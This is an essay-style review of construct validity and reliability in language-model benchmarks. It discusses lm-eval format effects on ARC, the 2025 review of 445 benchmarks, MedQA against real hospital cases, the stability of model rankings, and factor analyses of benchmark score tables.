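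Evaluators can also use a language model as a judge. It handles paraphrases far better, but it must itself be validated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to this practice. For example, a judge that gives longer answers higher scores may show convergent validity because good answers are often long, but lack discriminant validity because its scores also reflect length.

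Most benchmark designers have avoided the Key Problem by restricting the possible answers. They turn questions into multiple choice, or look for a known answer, such as a number, in the model's response. Mathematics and programming are easier to score because a program can often check the result, although the checks can miss unusual cases. Restricting the answers makes scoring easy and consistent, but it also changes the task, since choosing a diagnosis from four options is different from coming up with one.

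### How lm-eval runs a benchmark

In 2021, EleutherAI built lm-eval, the program that Zhang and colleagues used for GSM8K. Researchers had been rewriting each benchmark's code, often with small differences that they didn't report. Biderman and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to run any benchmark on any model with the same code.

For each benchmark, a short configuration file specifies where the questions come from, how to turn them into prompts, what to request from the model, and how to turn the output into a score. Maintainers increase the file's version number whenever they change something that affects the scoring. Users can save every answer, try a few questions before a full run, and see a standard error next to most scores.

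The program can make three kinds of request. It can ask a model to write text, measure how predictable the model finds a whole document, or calculate how probable the model considers a particular answer. For an answer *y* made of *m* tokens, following a prompt *x*, the last of these is

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

with the sum running from *i* = 1 to *m*. In a multiple-choice test, the program calculates this for each option and treats the most probable one as the model's choice. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method also works for models that have had no training in following instructions.

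Even this simple rule requires a decision about option length that can change the result. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.02, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. The second option's probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, so the program picks the first. If it divides the logarithm of each option's probability by the number of tokens, it picks the second. Without such a correction, the model's score depends partly on the length of the options.

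Someone also has to choose the prompt. The maintainers of lm-eval follow the procedure that model developers agree on, if there is one, and otherwise look for a clear official version. They explain that developers are hard to influence and often keep their best models private, so others must copy the developers' methods to compare results. This is a practical way to make scores comparable, but the prompt people already use may not be the one that best represents the construct.

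The first version of the paper openly postpones the question of validity to deal with other concerns. A later revision asks what, if anything, a benchmark measures, and complains that developers of recent models and benchmarks have largely ignored the debate about validity. It also notes that many people who work with language models trust the impression they get from an hour of use as much as they trust the benchmarks.

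### The same questions in two formats

The best evidence for their concern came from an experiment with lm-eval. They tested several models on ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part and a challenge part, in two formats that other researchers had used. In the *cloze* format, the prompt contains only the question, and lm-eval compares the probabilities of the full answers. In the letter format, which comes from the benchmark MMLU, the prompt also lists the options as A, B, C and D, and lm-eval compares the probabilities of the letters.

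On the easy questions, GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model that EleutherAI had released in 2022, scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the letter format. Guessing among four options would give about 25%. The results for the challenge questions were:

| Model | Cloze format | Letter format | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | −11.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | −14.3 |
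| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | +22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | +24.6 |

GPT-NeoX scored lower on the same science questions when the prompt included letters. The model and the questions were unchanged, so the difference must come from the format. If the benchmark is supposed to measure knowledge of science, that difference is construct-irrelevant variance. Biderman and colleagues examined the model's output and concluded that it had failed to follow the letter format.

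Changing the format raised some models' scores and lowered others', so it also changed the comparisons between models. Mixtral leads GPT-NeoX by 19 points in one format and by 55 in the other. If one developer reported Mistral-7B's score in the letter format and another reported Mixtral's in the cloze format, Mistral-7B would appear to be 16 points better than the larger Mixtral, although it is worse in both formats. Such a mix-up could easily happen, because Mixtral's developers had not reported their format. Biderman and colleagues inferred that it was probably the letter format, because they could not reproduce the published scores with the standard cloze method.

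Confidence intervals do not reveal the problem. With about 1,170 challenge questions, the 95% margin for Mixtral's cloze score is

1.96 × √(0.567 × 0.433 / 1,170) = 0.028,

or 2.8 points. This describes how much the score might change with other questions of the same kind. The change of format moved it by nearly nine times as much.

It is harder to say which score is closer to the truth. Messick distinguished irrelevant difficulty from *construct-irrelevant easiness*, in which clues in the format help people answer correctly for the wrong reasons. Both could have affected the ARC results. The letter format was irrelevantly difficult for GPT-NeoX, which could not use the letters. For Mixtral, the cloze format may have been irrelevantly difficult, because a model that knows the answer may still assign the official wording a low probability. But the letter format may also have made the questions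 too easy, because a model given all the options can rule some out.

Biderman and colleagues also found that the scoring rule alone can change results considerably. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, they kept the lettered options in the prompt but scored the full text of each answer instead of its letter. Mistral-7B fell from 58.6% to 48.3%, while Falcon-7B rose from 25.4% to 29.1%.

Whether the effect is irrelevant also depends on the construct. If a company needs a model that reliably replies with a single letter, GPT-NeoX's 26.5% is informative and its 72.4% is not much use. Messick's example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader ability that American mathematics teachers wanted to assess.

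The choice of format also influenced what developers did. In the revised paper, Biderman and colleagues consider what would have happened if the letter format had become standard in 2020. GPT-NeoX and similar models would have looked hopeless, and their developers might have blamed the training data and wasted much work trying to fix it. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that used lm-eval, some people did train their models to suit the test's exact format.

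These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because all five models are old and several were small even for their time. The 2026 study *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* found that format changes barely affected the stronger models, though it covered only GSM8K problems. A collapse like GPT-NeoX's is probably now limited to weak models. Smaller effects could still reverse the ranking of two leading models whose scores are a point apart.

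### Should reproducibility come first?

Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision and validity to accuracy, as do Raji and colleagues. The comparison suggests a reason to work on reliability first. Jacobs and Wallach note that unreliable measurements make validity harder to assess. When a teacher's rating goes from 6 to 96 in a year, there is little point in asking what the rating means. If every laboratory runs ARC with its own undocumented code, nobody can tell whether a surprising score reflects the model, the benchmark or a bug.

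The format experiment supports the same order of work, because a tool built for consistency made it possible to discover a validity problem. Since lm-eval kept everything else constant, the differences could be attributed to the format. Changing the format required editing a couple of lines in a configuration file.

But consistency alone would have hidden that problem. If everyone had used the letter format, GPT-NeoX would have scored about 26% on the easy questions in every laboratory, with a narrow confidence interval, and the agreement would have seemed to confirm the result. Evaluators learn about validity when they vary something that should not matter, as Campbell and Fiske did by measuring the same trait with different methods. Earlier, researchers in the BigScience Workshop had added a feature to lm-eval that runs one task with many prompts, and most of the workshop's papers reported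 the resulting range of scores, but few others adopted the practice.

People who build evaluation software can't know what every user wants to measure, so it makes sense for them to put reproducibility first. That priority makes much less sense for someone who wants to claim that a model knows science. That person has to decide what counts as knowing science before choosing a format, because the format determines whether GPT-NeoX passes or fails.

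### Is validity a correlation?

The first version of the paper defines validity as a correlation between scores and a real-world phenomenon, citing Messick's 1994 report *Standards-Based Score Interpretation*. The report concerns standards for what pupils should learn and how well they should perform. According to its abstract, the validity of performance standards depends on whether higher levels reflect more complex skills rather than "construct-irrelevant difficulty". This would aptly describe what the letter format did to GPT-NeoX, but it does not define validity as a correlation.

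Messick rejected such a definition. He wrote in the 1995 article that the role of validity could "by no means be fulfilled by a simple correlation coefficient" between a test and a criterion, and he counted correlations as only one kind of evidence. Biderman and colleagues may have used "correlate" loosely, to mean that a score should correspond to something real. Messick would have agreed with that, but they still attributed to him something closer to the view he spent years arguing against.

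Their results show why the difference matters. Across the five models in the table, scores in the cloze and letter formats correlate at about 0.98. Any outside measure that correlated strongly with one format would almost certainly correlate strongly with the other, so by the correlational definition the two formats would be about equally valid. Yet the letter-format scores of GPT-NeoX and Falcon suggest no knowledge of science. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, however many models are compared.

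Like Cronbach and Meehl, Messick recognised that a low correlation between a test and a criterion may be due to a flaw in the criterion. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, often ranks models differently from standard benchmarks. A low correlation between its rankings and a benchmark's might mean that the benchmark misses something users value, or that voters reward a confident tone.

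## The 2025 review of 445 benchmarks and the standards proposed that year

Raji and colleagues had shown that ImageNet and GLUE could not support the broadest claims based on them, but two famous cases can't show how common such problems are. In 2025, Bean and colleagues published a systematic review of 445 benchmarks for language models and a checklist for building better ones. Other researchers worked out how much evidence different claims need, and one group tested a medical benchmark against hospital records. Defenders of benchmarks argued that benchmarks are mainly used to rank models, which requires much less of them.

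### From 46,114 papers to 445

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The papers covered 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. Many of these only reported benchmark results for a new technique, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screen the titles and abstracts, which left 522. A team of 29 experts then checked these by hand and kept 445.

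The researchers tested the automatic step on 50 papers that they had also sorted themselves. The model kept eight of the nine papers they wanted, plus two they did not. The experts could later remove papers the model had wrongly kept, but they never saw the ones it had wrongly discarded. If the model missed one in nine throughout, the review lacks about 55 papers, though that estimate is based on only nine papers.

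The experts answered questions about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims of each benchmark.

| Part | What the benchmark or its paper does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Phenomenon | Uses a contested definition (among papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| Task | Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Task | Draws on data chosen for convenience | 27.0% |
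| Metric | Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Metric | Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Claims | Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Claims | Compares results with those on similar benchmarks | 35.2% |

Turning a plain-language request into a working database query is a complete real-world task. At the other extreme, some benchmarks have models read invented conversations and answer questions about what the speakers believe. An artificial task can still be a good one, as a spelling test can, but it provides little direct evidence that a model will be useful at work.

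The 53.4% figure is generous because the reviewers counted papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, which Cronbach and Meehl would have treated as a hypothesis to test. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but according to their codebook, most of these were benchmarks that reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 papers made an actual comparison.

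Reviewers judged that the claims fitted the authors' own definition in 435 cases and exceeded it in only 18. This is surprising given how often people complain about exaggerated claims. Perhaps the exaggeration mostly happens later, when developers announce their scores, or perhaps many definitions are loose enough to fit almost any claim.

Bean and colleagues also found that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area, which was almost inevitable with so many criteria. If real-world tasks, statistical tests and evidence of validity were independent of each other, fewer than 0.10 × 0.16 × 0.534 = 0.9% of papers, or about four of the 445, would have all three. The percentage for each criterion is more informative, provided that the reviewers agreed on what they were counting.

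### How far the reviewers agreed

Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where *P* is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agreed and *k* is the number of possible answers. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if both picked answers at random. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate.

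Agreement varied widely around that average. Reviewers agreed well on whether the claims fitted the definition (0.854), but much less on whether a paper assessed its benchmark's validity (0.305), whether a definition was contested (0.317), or how closely a task resembled real use (0.146).

κ was lowest for the most basic question, whether the paper defined its phenomenon at all. Reviewers agreed on 53.7% of papers, and with two possible answers κ is 2 × 0.537 − 1 ≈ 0.073. Even that may overstate their agreement beyond chance, because two people who each said "yes" to a random 78.2% of papers would agree 0.782² + 0.218² = 66% of the time. The sample is too small to show that the reviewers did worse than this, but it provides no evidence that they did better.

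The figure of 78.2% therefore depends heavily on how strict each reviewer was, and a different team might have reported 60% or 90%. The low share of papers with statistical tests is probably more reliable, because a reader can look for error bars, although the published agreement figures don't include that question. The review is good evidence that weak practices were widespread, though it gives only a rough idea of how widespread.

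Most papers had only one primary reviewer. A second person sorted that reviewer's answers into standard categories, and the reviewer checked the result, but this was not a second independent reading of the paper. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, those in specialist journals, and everything since 2024, so it misses some of the benchmarks that developers now cite most.

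### The eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and showed how they would apply them to GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's creators did | What Bean and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Described the problems as basic arithmetic that probes informal reasoning | A rating of how much reading comprehension and logical reasoning each problem needs |
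| Measure only the phenomenon | Gave their own models a calculator | A scoring program that does the arithmetic for every model |
| Construct a representative dataset | Gave the writers varied prompts and had people check the problems | Reworded versions of the questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote everything from scratch | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | Took no listed precautions | Secret questions, and a unique marker in the files that helps developers keep them out of training data |
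| Use statistical methods | Used a large sample and reported standard deviations over several runs | Nothing |
| Conduct an error analysis | None | A classification of mistakes, which later researchers produced |
| Justify construct validity | Explained how the set improved on earlier ones | An account of how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning |

The second recommendation would change the scores most directly. A model must do the arithmetic itself unless the evaluator provides a calculator, so two laboratories can get different scores for the same model. Bean and colleagues suggest that models answer with an expression. For the problem about the party with 36 sodas, a model would write 36 − (3 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 5), and the scoring program would calculate that 14 are left. A multiplication error would no longer look like a failure of reasoning. But a model that reasons well and writes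 the expression in the wrong notation would lose the point, and Bean and colleagues warn against such format problems in the same recommendation. Evaluators would have to test for this, for example by letting the model retry after a formatting error.

Separating reading from reasoning is harder. If a model fails mostly on problems with long, complicated sentences, its low score may reflect poor reading. Evaluators could check this with ratings of each problem, but not with the total score alone.

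Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K favourably as a test of school mathematics, mostly because of how its creators built it. That is a sensible way to judge content validity, but Cronbach and Meehl also wanted predictions about how high scorers would behave elsewhere. The checklist asks for comparisons with similar benchmarks and for a check on whether errors come from an unrelated skill, but a benchmark's creators could answer every item thoughtfully without showing that its scores predict anything outside the benchmark.

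The checklist also covers more than construct validity in Sjøberg and Bergersen's narrow sense. For example, it includes error bars, which they would place under statistical conclusion validity. The broader scope does no harm as long as benchmark creators don't confuse the two kinds of validity. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every skipped item. Software engineers' experience with "threats to validity" sections suggests that some authors will fill it in as a formality.

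### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

A checklist for building new benchmarks comes too late for someone who has to use an existing one, so Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim that person wants to make. A claim about a criterion, which can be observed directly, needs less evidence than a claim about a construct. Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts.

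Suppose a system answers 80% of the GPQA questions correctly, and its developer claims that it can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The benchmark measures almost exactly what the claim is about, so the developer doesn't have to define scientific reasoning. The developer must still show that the questions cover the three subjects (content validity) and that the result holds beyond the benchmark (external validity). The experts may have neglected some fields, so checking coverage requires a list of graduate topics and a count of the questions on each. To check whether the result holds elsewhere, the developer could test the system on questions by other writers. If it gets 78% of those right, the claim is well supported.

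Now suppose the developer claims that the same 80% shows general reasoning ability. Salaudeen and colleagues would require the evidence above and three further kinds:

- *Structural validity*: the test reflects the parts that a theory of reasoning says reasoning has.
- *Convergent validity*: systems that do well on GPQA also do well on other tests of reasoning, such as interactive assessments by people.
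- *Discriminant validity*: the scores don't merely reflect memorised science.

They found none of these established for GPQA. Its creators had compared experts with non-experts who could search Google, which partly separates reasoning from access to facts. But the participants worked under time limits, which may have lowered their scores regardless of how well they could reason. A developer could instead supply the relevant facts with each question. If weaker systems then caught up with stronger ones, the original gap was mostly due to knowledge.

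A third kind of claim falls between these two, that a score on one criterion predicts a score on another. A developer might claim that systems with higher GPQA scores will do better on the exams doctoral students must pass. This requires a correlation between the two sets of results, and Salaudeen and colleagues would accept the prediction even if nobody could say which ability produced the correlation. On this point they agree with Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who objected in 2007 to Messick's practice of putting every kind of evidence under construct validity.

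Guion's packers are a reason for caution, because long arms predicted fast packing only until someone moved the chairs. Similarly, GPQA scores may stop predicting exam results if developers start training their systems on questions in the style of GPQA, and a developer who never asked why the correlation existed will not know to expect the change.

A criterion also has to be specified in more detail than it first seems to need. In Biderman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-NeoX's accuracy on the same school science questions differed greatly between two formats. "Accuracy on science questions" therefore can't be measured directly until someone has chosen the format and the scoring rule. Kaner and Bond made a similar point about supposedly direct software metrics.

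Salaudeen and colleagues also consider the consequences of a mistake, and want much stricter evidence, including independent replication, for a claim about medical triage than for one about puzzle games. If doctors will act on a modest claim about a criterion, it may therefore need more support than a more ambitious claim about a construct.

### A medical benchmark and real patients

Medicine is a good field for testing benchmarks because hospitals keep records of the work the benchmarks are supposed to represent. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers used public benchmarks based on medical exams. The most common was MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing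 exam, each with a short description of a patient.

Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question with ten real cases from a large academic medical centre. If the correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they searched for doctors' notes that listed the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then tested whether models that got the question right also got the real cases right. They called this share α:

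α = P(correct on a real case | correct on the matching MedQA question).

The first three columns of figures come from their results. The last is a calculation from those figures, explained below.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Real-case accuracy | α, after a right MedQA answer | After a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
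| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Every model did worse on real cases than on MedQA. GPT-4 fell from 71% to 28%, while Llama 3 fell only from 54% to 48% and moved from sixth place to first. (Alaa and colleagues write that GPT-4 came top on MedQA, but their own figures put PMY MedLlama ahead.) The correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.06, which is close to zero, though Alaa and colleagues describe the relationship as modest. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 also often failed to give an answer on the real notes, and excluding it raises the correlation to 0.18.

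Alaa and colleagues also argue that MedQA has little predictive value because α is not much higher than a model's overall accuracy on real cases. This is the wrong comparison, because the overall figure already includes the cases that make up α. It is more informative to compare α with accuracy on cases whose matching question the model got wrong. Since each question has the same number of cases, that figure, β, follows from

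real-case accuracy = p × α + (1 − p) × β,

where *p* is the model's MedQA accuracy. For JSL MedLlama, 0.37 = 0.61 × 0.49 + 0.39 × β, so β is about 0.18. The model was right on 49% of real cases after a correct MedQA answer and on only 18% after a wrong one. The difference is large for four of the seven models and almost absent for GPT-4.

So a MedQA result helps predict which conditions a given model will handle, perhaps because some conditions are easy in both settings. But it does not help a hospital choose between these seven models, and people usually want benchmark scores for choosing between models.

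Alaa and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop in accuracy. MedQA offers a list of possible answers, and all the models did worse when the list was longer. Its patient descriptions contain little more than the question requires, while real notes mention many more medical concepts, often irrelevant ones. Compared with the hospital notes, MedQA also devotes a larger share of its questions to diagnosis and a smaller share to treatment. These are all forms of underrepresentation, since sifting through a messy record is part of a doctor's work.

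The criterion has problems of its own. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that two patients with the same diagnosis may not be clinically similar. The doctor's note also records only one doctor's decision, so a model that disagreed with a mistaken doctor would lose the point. The experiment used a single centre, and the models were already old by 2026. Alaa and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and it works well as one because other hospitals can repeat it.

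They want hospitals to do that. A hospital could run public benchmarks on models, compare the results with those on its own cases and publish only the validation figures, so that patients' records stay in the hospital. Developers could then choose benchmarks validated by hospitals similar to their customers' own. Some researchers would rather replace static benchmarks with simulated conversations with patients, or with studies of whether a model improves doctors' decisions. Alaa and colleagues reply that a simulation is also a constructed test that needs validating, and that most researchers can't install a model in a hospital to study it.

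### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a machine learning researcher, agrees with many of the complaints about benchmarks but thinks they leave the field's progress unexplained. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he observes that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on benchmarks. Statisticians recommended keeping test data private, but researchers put it on the internet and tuned their models to it for years. In theory this should have failed, yet the methods that won on ImageNet really were better. Hardt argues that this happened because rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not, which makes rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

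Much of the evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them using similar instructions. They then tested a decade's worth of models on 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

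Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 83% to 72%. By another common measure its loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. The order of the models, however, hardly changed. On ImageNet, new accuracy closely followed the line

new = 1.11 × original − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent, so a model that was ten points better on the old pictures was about eleven points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69.

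To explain the fall, Recht and colleagues divided the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

Here *L* is the error rate, *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the much larger collections of possible pictures that *S* and *S′* represent. The first part is the effect of years of tuning models to the old test set, the second is any difference between the two collections, and the last is chance, which could account for only about one point on ImageNet.

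Later, more accurate models lost less than earlier ones, even though their developers had had more opportunity to tune them, which is evidence against tuning as the cause. Recht and colleagues could also restore the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. A small, unintended difference in how people selected pictures had lowered the scores by over ten points.

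Other studies found the same pattern with less similar data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe one in which 16 ImageNet models ranked in nearly the same order on other image classification tasks as on ImageNet. In another, researchers created ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images deliberately unlike ImageNet, and trained six important ImageNet-era methods on it from scratch. The methods brought similar gains on both datasets.

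### What a stable ranking supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark result as one premise in an argument, as Kane treated a test score. They write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement *M* and some assumptions *A* together imply the inference *I*. Inferring that ImageNet accuracy holds for image classification in general requires the false assumption that scores stay about the same on other pictures. The assumption that models keep the same ranking on other pictures has good support, and it is enough to infer that the better model on ImageNet is usually better elsewhere.

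| Claim | Does a stable ranking support it? |
|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B at tasks of this kind | Yes, if the gap between them is large enough |
| A new training method is an improvement | Yes, if researchers compared the methods on the same training data |
| Model A will be right 83% of the time in use | No, because the scores changed while the ranking did not |
| Model A is good enough to use, or better than people | No, because this depends on the level of performance |
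| The benchmark measures reasoning | No, because something else may produce the same order |

The condition in the first row matters most at the top of a leaderboard. In Recht and colleagues' ImageNet results, the old ranking could separate good models from mediocre ones but could not identify the best one. On the new pictures, the leading model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, although both scored 72.2%.

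Only the last row concerns construct validity. If newer models are better at nearly everything, two benchmarks can rank them alike without measuring the same ability. For example, GSM8K scores can rise along with translation quality.

A ranking also has the faults of its scoring rule. In the ImageNet competition, a model could make five guesses per picture and needed only one to be right. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none. The second model seems to understand the picture better, particularly if the dog is sitting in a street, but a perfectly reproducible ranking could still put the first model ahead.

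This is consistent with Hardt's main point. Researchers can use a stable ranking to choose which of two designs to develop further without settling what vision is. But the ranking alone doesn't support claims about the level or nature of an ability, and Bean and colleagues were mostly concerned with such claims.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts Hardt's view of rankings and also calls specific accuracy figures essentially meaningless. Recht and colleagues' results don't support this second claim, because once they had fitted the line, accuracy on the old test set predicted accuracy on the new one very well. The figures have meaning, but converting them to a new setting requires collecting data there first.

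### Rankings of language models

Hardt doubts that the stability of the ImageNet era extends to language models. ImageNet researchers mostly trained their models on the same data, so a higher score reflected a better method. Developers train language models on huge, largely undisclosed collections of text, and a weaker model may score higher because its training included more material resembling the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who prepared better for the exam.

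In a post about joint work, Zhang (2026) reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 between the rankings of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, two typical benchmarks put 76% of pairs in the same order and 24% in opposite orders. A coding test and a history test should rank models differently, but Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found contradictory rankings even among benchmarks for similar skills, which is a failure of convergent validity.

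Question format can have the same effect on a single benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its rankings with those from HELM, an established evaluation project. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of the shared benchmarks but 0.25 on four that required free-text answers in an exact form. The correlation was probably lower on those four because the two projects prompted the models differently. Only three models appeared in both projects, so these averages are rough.

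Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a further problem. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's places, and model A beats model B on two tasks but loses to B on a third. A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Then two weak models enter, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on that task and its total rises to 6, so B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores avoids this reversal but treats a point on one task as equal to a point on another.

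Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt propose giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it, so that all the models are equally prepared. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) presents a version that needs only one question with a known answer. The model trains first on that question and then on the rest of the benchmark without seeing the answers, where it receives a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

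Wang and Heckel tried this on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. The two benchmarks ranked the models quite differently at first and much more similarly after the practice. Wang and Heckel also compared a base model with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. Those versions scored an average of 27 points higher in the published results, but the gap almost disappeared after the practice. Much of what had looked like better reasoning may have been familiarity with the type of task, although a few models, such as one trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage.

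Equal preparation changes what the benchmark measures, from how well a model performs as released to how well it could perform after practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt acknowledge this and call the second quantity *potential*. A company that intends to train a model further should care about potential, but a hospital that will use the model as delivered should care about its performance as released. The hospital also needs to know how accurate the model is, not just how it ranks. Even if MedQA had ranked Alaa and colleagues' seven models perfectly, the top one would still have been wrong on 52% of real cases.

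## Estimating capabilities from tables of benchmark scores, 2023 to 2026

A table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark lets researchers check convergent and discriminant validity without writing new questions. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. If they don't, the table gives no reason to distinguish mathematical reasoning from a general tendency to score well.

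The research group Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Correlations should be higher within a category, and they were, but the gap is small. Epoch AI calls these correlations a high degree of agreement, although Zhang presented a similar result as disagreement. Zhang's average Kendall's τ of 0.52 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.71 if scores are normally distributed.

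### The latent factor model

A *latent factor model* explains such correlations by assuming that a few unobserved variables, called factors, lie behind many scores. With one factor, a model's score on a benchmark is

score = loading × factor + error.

The *loading* measures how strongly the benchmark responds to the factor. The error covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, such as confusing instructions or mistakes in the answer key. If the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The factor explains 64% of the variance in the first benchmark and 49% in the second.

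Researchers only see the correlations, so they have to calculate the loadings from them. With three benchmarks, they can use the method Schimmack applied to ratings of kindness, which gives the square of each loading.

Researchers can show that the one-factor model is wrong with four benchmarks, but rarely with three, because some set of three loadings will reproduce most sets of three positive correlations. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.56, two history benchmarks also correlate at 0.56, and each mathematics benchmark correlates at 0.20 with each history benchmark. If there were only one factor, the product of the two correlations within subjects (0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31) would equal the product of two correlations across subjects (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04). The products differ, so the researchers need a second factor and have some evidence that the two subjects involve different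 abilities.

When there are several factors, each benchmark has a loading on every factor. *Exploratory* factor analysis estimates all the loadings. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, the researcher first sets some loadings to zero, for example by assuming that a history quiz has nothing to do with a mathematics factor, and the data may then contradict the theory. Like the multitrait-multimethod matrix, neither method can separate an ability from a question format that all the benchmarks share.

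### Three factors or one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran an exploratory factor analysis on the scores of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance.

They acknowledged that the fit was poor. The comparative fit index, a common measure, was 0.70, but researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian method gave similar factors, though it used the same 29 models and so could not make up for the small sample.

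Two versions of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.11 and 3.58 on the reasoning factor. The next-highest model scored 1.04, and most of the others were slightly below zero. Based on the published scores, those two models account for about 78% of the variance in the factor scores. The factor might represent reasoning or anything else that OpenAI's largest tuned models did well at the time. A task about recognising toxic comments loaded on it at 0.83, while the two tasks meant to test deductive reasoning loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28.

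Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In a later revision, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but the confirmatory model with those four abilities failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible.

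They then explored the data and settled on a general factor that affected all 12 tests, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. This version fitted well, but they tested it on the same data that had suggested it. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, so skill at MMLU's multiple-choice format would have looked like general ability.

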